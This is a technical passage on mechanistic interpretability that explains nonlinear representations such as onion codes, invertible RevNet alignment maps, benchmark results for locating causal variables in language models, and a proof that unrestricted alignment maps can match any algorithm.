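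An earlier result in Mistral 7B had suggested a continuous circle of days, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved hidden states towards the circle's centre rather than into the gaps between days.

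Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently. But for weekdays, a curve through seven points seems to be accurate at those points and only a guess elsewhere.

Curved variables also cause problems for sparse autoencoders. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a small group of dictionary directions can span the whole curve, or many directions can each cover a short stretch. In practice, they found a messy mixture of the two. A researcher who inspects one direction at a time could therefore mistake part of a circle for a separate feature.

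### A code that no subspace can separate

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine tokens, from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. The networks were GRUs, the type of recurrent network also used in the counting experiments, with 48 to 1,024 neurons. Each repeated at least 95% of new lists perfectly. At the end of the input, the hidden state has to hold the whole list.

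The largest networks give each position in the list its own subspace. The smallest ones reuse the same directions for every position and vary the magnitude instead, so the first token makes a large contribution, the second a smaller one, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off one layer at a time.

In a version with one neuron and two tokens, a counts as +1 and b as −1, and the second position contributes 0.4 times as much as the first. The neuron's value is then 1.4 for the list (a,a), 0.6 for (a,b), −0.6 for (b,a) and −1.4 for (b,b). The sign gives the first token. For (a,b), the network outputs a, receives it back as its next input, and subtracts 1. This leaves −0.4, so the second token is b. Any factor below 0.5 also works for longer lists, within the limits of numerical precision, because the later contributions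 together stay smaller than the current one.

Suppose we want to replace only the base's second token with the source's. The base is (a,b), which gives the neuron a value of 0.6, and the source is (b,a), which gives −0.6. The result should be (a,a), which gives 1.4. With a single neuron, a linear map can only copy the source's whole value or leave the base unchanged, and neither gives 1.4.

Adding neurons doesn't help if the two positions still share their directions. As with the rotations and general linear maps above, every linear swap adds P(h_s − h_b) to the base, where P is a fixed matrix. Let d be the change in the hidden state when the first token changes from b to a. Changing the second token from b to a changes the hidden state by 0.4d. To copy the second token and ignore the first, P would have to leave 0.4d unchanged and send d to zero, which no matrix can do. A nonlinear map can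 separate the two tokens because it can compute the first token, subtract its contribution, and use what remains as a separate coordinate.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses on the trained networks. First, they used DAS to look for a linear subspace for the token at each position, letting the method learn how many coordinates each position needed. Next, they looked for linear subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they designed an intervention for the onion code. To replace the token at position j, it computes

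h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new token] − E[old token]), where s_j = gγʲ + βj + b.

Here E holds one learned vector per token, and s_j is the scale for position j. The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron has its own scale, so g, γ, β and b each contain one learned number per neuron. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended list.

| Neurons | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs of tokens | Onion |
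|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Both linear methods fail completely on the two smallest networks, although DAS can evidently find linear subspaces in small networks that have them. To check whether DAS works with so few neurons, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as input, and so could not peel off tokens one by one. In these GRUs, the linear swap of pairs succeeded 95% of the time with 64 neurons, and the swap of single tokens reached 100% with 128.

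The onion intervention needs a similar check because it also works on the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it can imitate the way those networks store tokens one after another. A high score for the onion intervention therefore doesn't establish an onion code by itself. The case for an onion code in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear swaps and on the GRUs' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In a small network, the gates all close gradually together, which would produce the shrinking magnitudes, whereas in a large one, different gates close sharply at different positions.

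There are two further reasons to trust the result. With 64 neurons, the intervention has about 2,200 learned parameters, only slightly more than the roughly 2,000 free parameters of a rotation. It also doesn't succeed on every network, reaching only 41% on the 64-neuron networks that received no feedback.

On the 64-neuron networks, a probe built to extract one token at a time recovered the complete list 97% of the time. A linear probe recovered it 1% of the time, and a small neural network that predicted all the tokens at once recovered it 4% of the time, so nonlinearity alone was not enough to read the code. A researcher who had tried only these two general-purpose probes might have concluded that the hidden state did not contain the list.

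It isn't clear how common such codes are. An onion representation suits a list that the network reads back in order, but it would work poorly for information needed in any other order. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs. They argue that large language models might also benefit from compact codes, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few neurons, but they did not test any.

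### Redefining the variable

A linear map may also fail because the researcher has chosen an awkward variable. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on lists of moves and used probes on its hidden states to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear ones did well. Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes could identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Adding or subtracting the corresponding directions changed the moves that the model predicted. Geiger and colleagues cite the first result as a possible example of a nonlinear representation and the second as a reason to doubt it.

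Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and another coordinate t, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t = 1, so black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, so the representation looks nonlinear when the board is described by colour, even though "mine or theirs" is a single coordinate.

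The onion experiments contain a milder example. In GRUs with 256 neurons, linear swaps worked 18% of the time for single tokens but 97% for pairs of tokens. For the smallest networks, Csordás and colleagues found no redefinition of the variables that helped.

Redefining a variable to fit a linear subspace is useful only if the new variable also belongs to an algorithm that explains the network's behaviour. A perfect swap isn't enough to show this, because a linear map can perfectly swap any variable we define as whatever some linear subspace holds. "Mine or theirs" easily meets the condition because the legal moves in Othello depend on whose turn it is.

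### Is there an example in a pretrained language model?

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable nonlinearly. The onion networks don't count, because they are small and learned only one task, and neither does the Othello model. A counterexample would need a variable that the language model uses, a nonlinear map that can swap its value, and good evidence that no linear subspace of reasonable size would allow the same swap.

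None of the 2026 results above meets that standard. The circles and helices lie in linear subspaces of a few dimensions. Feucht and colleagues swapped their variables successfully with linear maps, so their work, if anything, supports the statement. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that straight lines are poor paths between values. They did not show that swapping a linear subspace fails, and they changed outputs instead of intermediate variables. If Gupta and colleagues are right about the weekdays, a nonlinear map is even less necessary, since a linear swap only has to move between seven points.

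Two other works come closer to challenging the statement. *Perturbation* (2026) describes linear DAS as too expressive, because it finds structure in untrained models, and as not expressive enough, because it can't find nonlinear structure. The second criticism describes the method correctly, but it includes no example of a variable in a language model that the method has missed.

The other is a public comparison of interpretability methods, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team entered two methods for locating causal variables in language models and achieved significant gains with low-dimensional, nonlinear projections. This is the most relevant kind of evidence, but a higher score does not yet show that a linear subspace misses or misdescribes a variable. The gain may come from the low dimensionality or from better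 training, and a nonlinear map can do some of the computation itself, as the map from D1 and D2 did for hierarchical equality. The carry in two-digit addition is worth testing more closely.

So the statement appears to stand, though it is weaker evidence for linearity than it sounds. Geiger and colleagues point out that most research on language models assumes that linear maps will find the relevant variables if they exist. When a linear search fails, a researcher may conclude that the model doesn't use the variable and so overlook a nonlinear representation of it.

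## How nonlinear invertible maps are built and how well they do

A researcher who suspects that a linear search has overlooked a variable can repeat the search with a nonlinear alignment map. As in the linear search, they encode two hidden states, swap some coordinates, decode the result, and let the network continue. Decoding requires inverting the map. This is usually easy for a matrix, but an ordinary neural network may have no inverse, so researchers build the map from steps that they can undo exactly.

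### Why the map needs an exact inverse

After a swap, the coordinates combine parts of two encodings and may not be the encoding of any input. Because φ is a bijection, they still decode to exactly one hidden state, which the later layers of the network need as input.

An exact inverse also ensures that any change in the output comes from the swap. If we encode a hidden state and decode it without changing anything, the network should receive the same hidden state it had before. An autoencoder, which learns to encode a vector and then rebuild it, usually returns a close but inexact copy. The copy may lack information that the network needs, so the output can change even when the base and the source are the same input. IIA would then depend partly on how well the autoencoder rebuilds hidden states.

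Sparse autoencoders also lose part of the hidden state. A researcher can add the lost part of the base's hidden state back after decoding, which restores the original state exactly when nothing was swapped. But if the lost part carries information about the variable, the altered state will contain both the new value and traces of the old one.

### A block that can always be undone

For their nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues use reversible residual networks, or RevNets, which Gomez and colleagues introduced in 2017 as a way to save memory during training. A RevNet divides the hidden state into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and passes them through a series of blocks. Each block computes

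y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁),

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the block, we recover the second half first and then use it to recover the first:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)

x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂).

F and G can be any networks with inputs and outputs of the right size, even if they have no inverses of their own. Suppose F squares its input, G takes the absolute value, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is −3. Then y₁ = 2 + 9 = 11 and y₂ = −3 + 11 = 8. Going backwards, x₂ = 8 − 11 = −3 and x₁ = 11 − 9 = 2. Both 3 and −3 square to 9, but the inverse doesn't need to undo F, because it recovers x₂ first, computes F(x₂) again, and subtracts it from y₁.

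Each line of the block is a coupling step that keeps one half fixed and shifts the other by an amount that depends on the fixed half. One step can do little, but a series that alternates between the halves can do a great deal, including rotation. For example, three steps turn the point (3,1) by 90 degrees. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives (2,1), adding the first to the second gives (2,3), and subtracting the second from the first again gives (−1,3). A RevNet with enough blocks can reproduce any rotation this way, but a shallow one may not.

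Training works as it does in DAS, except that the adjustments go to the weights of F and G instead of a rotation matrix.

Coupling steps are also standard in normalizing flows, which are generative models that turn random noise into realistic data through an invertible function. Training a flow requires knowing the probability it gives to each example, which depends on how much the function stretches or compresses the space around that example. *Invertible Neural Network Adapter for One-Step Flow Matching in Robot Manipulation* (2026) shows that this stretching or compression is easy to calculate for coupling steps because their matrix of derivatives has ones along the diagonal and zeros on one side of it. The determinant is therefore 1, and the step leaves volumes unchanged.

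An alignment map uses the same steps as a flow but doesn't need the probabilities, which makes its training less demanding in one respect. It only has to produce the right outputs after swaps, not learn what realistic data look like, and the loss doesn't require the altered hidden states to resemble real ones.

Some other flows are only approximately invertible in practice. *UniSteer* (2026) edits a language model's activations with a flow defined by a differential equation. It runs the flow part of the way backwards, conditioned on a description of the current text, and then forwards, conditioned on a description of the desired text. A computer has to solve the equation in small steps, which introduces errors. For example, if a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own value, one simple step of length 0.1 takes it from 1 to 1.1, but the same step backwards takes it from 1.1 to 0.99, not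 back to 1. Coupling steps can be inverted exactly, apart from rounding error.

### Swapping a height above a curve

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and that the network uses the height of the point (h₁, h₂) above a parabola:

z₂ = h₂ − h₁².

We keep z₁ = h₁ as the other coordinate. This map is a single coupling step, which subtracts a function of h₁ from h₂. To decode, we add the function back, so h₂ = z₂ + h₁².

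Let the base's hidden state be (2,5) and the source's be (0,−1). They encode to (2,1) and (0,−1), so the base has a height of 1 and the source has a height of −1. Replacing the base's height with the source's gives (2,−1), which decodes to (2,3). This is correct because every hidden state with a height of −1 lies on the curve h₂ = h₁² − 1, and (2,3) is the point on that curve where h₁ is still 2. Copying the raw value of h₂ from the source instead would give the hidden state (2,−1), which has a height of −5 and so lies on neither the base's curve nor the source's.

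No other linear map would solve this. A linear swap changes the base state by P(h_s − h_b), so it must make the same change whenever the difference between the two hidden states is the same. Here that difference is (−2,−6), and the correct change is (0,−2). With (3,8) as the base and (1,2) as the source, the difference is again (−2,−6), but the height should rise from −1 to 1, so the correct change is (0,2).

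In practice, F would be a trained network that only approximates h₁². The inverse would still be exact, because decoding adds back whatever encoding subtracted, but the heights would be slightly wrong.

A reversible block can also separate the onion code that Csordás and colleagues found in small GRUs. Take the earlier one-neuron version, where (a,b) was 0.6 and (b,a) was −0.6, and suppose that the layer also has a spare neuron, which always holds 0. The block then works as follows:

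1. Add the sign of the code to the spare neuron. The spare neuron now holds the first token, as +1 for a or −1 for b.
2. Subtract the spare neuron from the code. What remains is the second token's contribution, either 0.4 or −0.4.

With the first token's coordinate listed first, the block maps the base (a,b) to (1, −0.4) and the source (b,a) to (−1, 0.4). Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0.4). Inverting the block then gives a code of 1.4 and returns the spare neuron to 0, which is exactly the hidden state for (a,a). The spare neuron is necessary because a single coordinate could not hold the two tokens separately.

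### Depth, width and the number of swapped coordinates

A researcher can make a RevNet more flexible in three ways. Adding blocks makes it deeper and lets the two halves affect each other more times. Adding neurons to F and G makes it wider and lets each shift be a more complicated function. Assigning more coordinates to the variable makes each swap bring in more of the source. If the swap covers every coordinate, it inserts the source's whole hidden state, and the choice of φ makes no difference.

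These settings can quickly produce a large map. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 free parameters, while a RevNet with ten blocks has 5,600 if F and G each have one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

Sutter and colleagues tested the effect on networks with 16 neurons per layer, trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, IIA fell substantially by the third layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a RevNet of ten blocks and a width of 16, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, both for the algorithm with two equalities and for the one with only the left equality. In a separate experiment on the first layer with a single block, IIA rose with the width of the block and with the number of coordinates per variable.

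The scores in the third layer may be high because the network still holds the equalities there in a nonlinear form, or because the RevNet is computing them from whatever information is left. IIA doesn't distinguish between the two, and the second is a serious possibility, since similar maps also reach high IIA on untrained networks.

For the algorithm that copies the first object, IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, including the RevNet. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states did encode the first object but that the RevNet was too small to isolate it. A low IIA therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing, whether the map is linear or nonlinear.

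### Invertible maps can use the wrong coordinates

An invertible map loses no information, but its coordinates may not be ones the network uses. In the parabola example, we could subtract h₁³ or any other function of h₁ from h₂ instead of h₁². Each of these maps has an exact inverse, so it returns unedited hidden states unchanged, but only subtracting h₁² gives the height that the network uses. If later layers ignored h₂, the height would still be a valid coordinate, but swapping it would have no effect.

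Interchange interventions can reveal that a coordinate has no effect, because the network's output stays the same when the algorithm's output changes. They did not reveal that unit D1 was unused in the earlier circuit, where IIA was 100%. The map there had the same structure as a coupling step, keeping D1 fixed and using it to make a reversible change to D2.

The block for the onion code also does some computation, since it identifies the first token and subtracts it, but the GRU does the same thing when it repeats the list. To tell whether the map's computation matches the network's, we have to examine the network as well as the map.

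Nonlinear maps can also move hidden states further than rotations can. With a rotation, a swap adds only a projection of the difference between the source and the base, so the altered state is never further from the base than the source is. In the parabola example with a nonlinear map, the base (0,50) and the source (10,0) are about 51 apart, but swapping h₁ while keeping the height gives (10,150), which is about 100 from the base. These larger moves make it more likely that a swap creates a hidden state unlike any that a real input produces.

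### A common test for different maps

It is hard to compare methods when each team chooses its own models and tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to provide a common test. In one of its two tracks, entrants try to locate causal variables in language models. They submit a map, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that carry the variable. The organisers then perform the swaps on a private test set. The track has five tasks:

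- Simple multiple-choice questions, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The algorithm finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up the letter beside it.
- School science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, with the same algorithm.
- Questions about cities, from a dataset called RAVEL. The variables are the city's continent, country and language.
- Sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The variables are the identity and position of the repeated name, and the score is a prediction error instead of IIA.
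- Addition of numbers with up to two digits.

The swaps test whether a map can separate variables that usually change together. In the multiple-choice task, suppose the correct choice is fourth in the base and second in the source, and the two questions use different letters. Swapping the position should make the model give the second letter in the base, while swapping the answer should make it give the correct letter from the source. In RAVEL, swapping a city's country should change the answer to a question about its country but not the answer to a question about its language. Half of the RAVEL questions ask about the swapped variable and half ask about a different one, so replacing the whole hidden state gets many of them wrong.

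For addition, Mueller and colleagues propose the method taught in schools. Let the two numbers have tens digits x₁₀ and y₁₀ and ones digits x₁ and y₁. The algorithm computes

carry = 1 if x₁ + y₁ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

ones digit of the answer = remainder of (x₁ + y₁) ÷ 10

leading digits of the answer = x₁₀ + y₁₀ + carry.

The benchmark tests only the carry. The paper says a carry occurs when the ones digits sum to "greater than 10", but a sum of exactly 10 also needs one. In the base problem, 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source problem, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Swapping that value into the base problem reduces the tens digit from 4 to 3 and leaves the ones digit at 2, so the model should answer 32.

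A swap with no effect would score about 25% on the addition test. Half of the test pairs are random, and about half of those have equal carries, and for those the swap should not change the answer. In the other half of the test pairs, the carries always differ, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71.

The benchmark's baselines include DAS with rotations, swapping the whole hidden state, and swapping selected neurons, sparse autoencoder features or principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most). DAS generally did best, as we might expect, since it is the only baseline that learns its directions from the algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

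DAS did poorly on the carry. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an IIA of 65% in its best layer and 54% on average across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, it reached only 35% and 31%, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. Selecting neurons did slightly better in Gemma. They suggest that the models differ because a number such as 47 is one token in Llama, while each digit is a separate token in Gemma.

Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low scores. The models may not compute a carry, or they may represent it nonlinearly, perhaps in something like an onion code. The first reason is plausible for Llama, because Feucht and colleagues later found that this model represents sums on circles, and a model that does so may not need a separate carry. But because the carry might instead be represented nonlinearly, Mueller and colleagues hoped that more complex maps would do better.

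### The nonlinear entries in the shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task turned the benchmark into a competition. Arad and colleagues describe the two entries in the causal-variable track, both submitted by Hirlimann and colleagues and based on DAS. The "nonlinear" entry adds a small neural network at the stage where DAS mixes the features of the base and the source. This network multiplies the features by a matrix, applies the smooth activation function GELU, multiplies by a second matrix, and applies tanh, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. The "orthogonal" entry keeps only the tanh.

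The table gives IIA for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team had no score for that variable.

| Variable | Whole hidden state | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 53% (62%) | 75% (83%) | 84% (89%) | 83% (89%) |
| City's country | 47% (53%) | 58% (64%) | 70% (79%) | 70% (78%) |
| City's language | 47% (57%) | 63% (70%) | 72% (79%) | 72% (79%) |
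| Position of the correct choice | 46% (68%) | 77% (91%) | – | 81% (94%) |
| Letter of the correct choice | 77% (100%) | 94% (100%) | – | 95% (100%) |
| Carry | 35% (45%) | 54% (65%) | 53% (65%) | – |

The improvement on RAVEL is large, averaging 8 to 12 points across layers. The multiple-choice results are less impressive. The private test set for that task has only 50 questions, and in some layers swapping the whole hidden state already transfers the letter perfectly. Results for Qwen 2.5 0.5B were similar. The two entries gained 3 to 4 points over DAS on the letter. On the position, the nonlinear entry gained 3 points and the orthogonal one gained nothing.

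On the carry variable, where there was some reason to expect a nonlinear representation, the orthogonal entry did no better than DAS. The nonlinear entry has no score, so the competition did not show whether the carry is represented nonlinearly. Even a high score might not have shown this, because a flexible map can produce a spurious carry variable.

The RAVEL results don't establish that Llama represents facts about cities nonlinearly, because the maps in the two entries may not be exactly invertible. Arad and colleagues don't describe either one that way, and the added layers don't guarantee it. GELU falls slightly below zero and then rises again, so it can turn two different inputs into the same output. Tanh gives each input a different output, but its outputs all lie between −1 and 1, so the decoder generally can't recover a hidden state exactly unless it applies tanh's inverse.

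The nonlinear entry uses its extra network only during training. If the evaluation uses the DAS rotation without that network, the map is exactly invertible but also linear. Its higher score would then show that the extra network helped training find a better linear subspace than the one ordinary DAS found.

The orthogonal entry is no better evidence for nonlinearity. Suppose φ rotates the hidden state and applies tanh to each coordinate, and φ⁻¹ undoes both steps. Each swapped coordinate then passes through tanh and back through its inverse, so the resulting hidden state is the same as with the rotation alone. The tanh can affect the swap only if the decoder doesn't undo it. In that case the map isn't exactly invertible, since a coordinate of 2 would come back as 0.96 even without a swap. The gain over DAS must therefore come from the training, differences in settings such as the number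 of coordinates, or an intervention that is no longer a pure swap.

The RAVEL scores fit this reading. The nonlinear entry and the orthogonal one differ by at most one point, although the nonlinear one is far more flexible during training. Arad and colleagues also call for further controls, because an expressive map may learn the causal variable instead of finding it in the model.

### Editing and steering through an invertible network

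Researchers used invertible networks for interpretability before they used them to test causal abstraction. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) used one to translate the hidden representations of vision models into separate factors for meaningful concepts. The translation lost no information, so they could change one factor and map the result back to a representation with that concept altered. They also used the method to build image generators. They aimed to understand and edit representations, not to match a network to a hypothesised algorithm.

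Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, take a similar approach to steering language models. The usual method adds the same vector to every hidden state, for instance the average difference between hidden states with and without some behaviour. Their method, INNSteer, trains a small invertible network φ whose coordinates make the behaviour easier to control with a straight shift. It encodes the hidden state, adds a vector v, and decodes:

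h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + v).

If φ were a matrix W, this would simplify to h + W⁻¹v, which is ordinary steering with a different vector. With a nonlinear φ, the same v can move different hidden states in different directions. For example, with the parabola map, a shift of 1 in the first coordinate moves the hidden state (2,5) to (3,10) and (0,1) to (1,2). Both points start 1 above the curve and stay 1 above it. Adding the vector (1,5) to both hidden states would give the same result for the first but move the second to (1,6), which is 5 above the curve.

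According to Nguyen and Le, INNSteer gave better control than linear steering, earlier nonlinear methods, and methods that transport one group of hidden states towards another. They tested it on behavioural traits and safety benchmarks across several families and sizes of language model, and the models' text remained largely fluent.

How much a nonlinear method outperforms a linear one probably depends on the layer. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientiousness with ordinary linear vectors. Steering at layer 15 helped, steering at early layers did almost nothing, and steering at some other layers was worse than not steering. A nonlinear method could therefore look much better than a linear one if the linear vectors were applied at a poor layer.

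For someone looking for causal variables, INNSteer's results mainly show that an invertible network can be a practical way to control a large model. Nguyen and Le train φ to make a behaviour easy to control, and they judge it by the text the model produces. They don't specify an intermediate variable or predict what should happen when its value is replaced with the one from another input. INNSteer may work well because φ follows curves the model uses, or because a more flexible function offers more ways to push the output in the desired direction.

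## The proof that unrestricted maps can match any algorithm

In the circuit with D1 and D2, a nonlinear map produced a working left equality that the circuit never used. Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen with almost any network. Under five assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, there is an alignment map that makes the two agree after every interchange intervention. The existence of a map with perfect IIA is therefore not evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

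### The theorem and its assumptions

Formally, Theorem 1 states that the algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network. In other words, φ may be any bijection, but every swapped value must come from a real run. The assumptions are:

1. **Countable inputs.** We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. **Injectivity.** No two inputs share a hidden state at any layer.
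3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that makes the later layers choose it outright, without a tie.
4. **Sufficient size.** Each causal variable can have its own neuron, with variables that depend on others in later layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. **A solved task.** The network gives the correct output on every input.

"Any algorithm" here means any that gives the same outputs as the network when nobody intervenes. It can reach those outputs in any way that fits the network's size. For hierarchical equality, it could compute both equalities, only the left one, or neither.

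### An example with two inputs

Suppose the only inputs are A = (a,a,b,c) and B = (d,e,f,f), and the algorithm's one variable is the left equality. The output is false for both inputs. As before, swapping B's left equality into A makes the output true. Swapping A's left equality into B also makes it true, because both pairs then count as equal.

Suppose a layer of the network has two neurons, with hidden state (−1,0) for A and (−2,0) for B, and the later layers output true only when the first neuron is positive. The network gets both inputs right, even though its later layers don't compare two equalities.

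We let φ encode A as (1,1) and B as (2,2), and assign the first coordinate to the left equality. That coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can read the variable from it, with 1 meaning true and 2 meaning false. The second coordinate also identifies the input, and we leave it unassigned.

Swapping the first coordinate produces two mixed codes, (2,1) and (1,2), that neither input produces. We can choose which hidden states they decode to. The algorithm's output is true in both cases, so we pick two unused hidden states with a positive first neuron:

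| Code | How it arises | Algorithm's output | Decoded hidden state | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | A unchanged | false | (−1,0) | false |
| (2,2) | B unchanged | false | (−2,0) | false |
| (2,1) | A with B's left equality | true | (5,0) | true |
| (1,2) | B with A's left equality | true | (6,0) | true |

IIA is 100%. We can match the same network to a different algorithm by changing only the last two rows. Suppose this new algorithm's variable is the final answer. Swapping one false answer for another leaves the output false, so we decode the mixed codes to (−5,0) and (−6,0) instead, and IIA is 100% again.

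No linear map can match the left-equality algorithm here. A linear swap adds P(h_s − h_b) to the base, so it adds a vector to A when B is the source and subtracts the same vector from B when A is the source. The two altered hidden states therefore have the same sum as the original two, (−3,0), so their first neurons can't both be positive.

### The general construction

The proof extends this idea to any number of inputs and builds φ one layer at a time. At each layer that holds a causal variable, it takes five steps:

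1. Collect every hidden state that the layer can have before a swap there, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. Call these the visited states.
2. Give each visited state a code whose coordinates all differ from the corresponding coordinates of every other code. Any one coordinate then identifies the state.
3. List the mixed codes that swaps can produce. In each, a swapped coordinate identifies its source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, which is enough to work out the algorithm's output.
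4. Decode each mixed code to its own unused hidden state, chosen so that the network gives that output.
5. Pair the remaining hidden states with the remaining codes in any one-to-one way, so that φ is a bijection on the whole space.

In step 2, there are always enough different values because each coordinate can be any real number. The real numbers are uncountable, so no list, even an infinite one, can contain them all. The visited states are countable because the inputs are, and the mixed codes are countable too.

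Step 4 requires enough unused hidden states for each output. By the assumption of reachable outputs, at least one hidden state makes the network choose a given output without a tie. Because the network is continuous, all hidden states close enough to that one lead to the same choice. There are uncountably many of these, and removing the visited states, or those already used for other mixed codes, still leaves uncountably many.

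(Sutter and colleagues' own recipe for step 5 traces hidden states back through a chain, and with infinitely many inputs a chain might never end. The step is still possible, because the remaining hidden states and the remaining codes are equally numerous.)

The result satisfies the full definition of causal abstraction and gives a perfect IIA. Because every coordinate identifies a visited state, a function τ can read the correct value of each variable from its coordinate, even after a swap. But φ is in effect a lookup table. It identifies the base and the source, looks up what the algorithm would output, and gives the network a hidden state that produces that output.

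### Why the network must solve the task

Without a swap, or when the base and source are the same input, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network's output doesn't change. So if the network in the example had answered true for A, no choice of φ could have corrected it.

This restriction affects only a few pairs in a typical experiment. Of the 6,561 pairs of base and source in the 81-input version of hierarchical equality, only 81 use the same input twice. For the other 6,480, φ can decode the mixed code to a hidden state with the desired output. If the remaining assumptions held, a network that got every input wrong could still have an IIA of 98.8%. This helps explain how Sutter and colleagues could also match algorithms to networks that had not learned the task.

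### Do different inputs have different hidden states?

Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely satisfies the injectivity assumption at every layer, meaning that with probability 1, no two inputs share a hidden state. This assumption may seem the least plausible because neural networks often appear to discard information, as when an activation function that turns every negative number into zero merges two inputs. But for two inputs to share a hidden state in such a transformer, some weight would have to equal one exact number determined by the other weights. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of doing so, and the total probability over countably many pairs of inputs is still zero.

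This proof covers only untrained transformers, and it treats the activations at all token positions in a layer as one hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to trained models and to the last token's hidden state alone.

The proof relies on the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states being an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token that differs to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. A step of gradient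 descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set with none, so the probability stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

The result requires a limit on prompt length, step sizes between 0 and 1, and analytic activation functions such as GELU or tanh. A person could still create a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the vectors that represent them in the first layer).

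Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several language models and found none. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart, 1,000 times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every possible next token to each, which gave 343 billion pairs per model and again no collisions. In another test, they recovered 100 out of 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at one layer.

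The small network for hierarchical equality has no such guarantee, so Sutter and colleagues tested it on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeating the test ten times. They found no collisions, but some hidden states were extremely close. In the third layer, the closest pairs were about 0.0003 apart on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different outputs. The network placed inputs with the same answer close together. A map can still use the small differences to tell these inputs apart, but it may need great precision.

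These results don't establish everything the proof needs. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, hidden states altered in one layer must also stay distinct in later ones, even though no input produces them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer can be one-to-one on the inputs it receives but isn't on arbitrary vectors, because components such as normalisation layers aren't one-to-one. The problem doesn't arise when all the variables are in one layer, as in the algorithms for hierarchical equality.

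Rounding can also break injectivity. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models at full precision or when activations are rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values per neuron, caused a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

### Can every layer produce every output?

A language model's last layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's vector. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. This mismatch, known as the softmax bottleneck, limits the combinations of scores the model can produce and can make some tokens impossible to choose.

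Suppose the hidden state is a single number h and three tokens have the vectors 1, 2 and 3. Their scores are h, 2h and 3h. The third token scores highest if h is positive, and the first scores highest if h is negative. The second token's score is always the average of the other two, so it can only tie for the highest score, which happens when h is zero and all three scores are equal. This is also why the theorem's assumption excludes ties.

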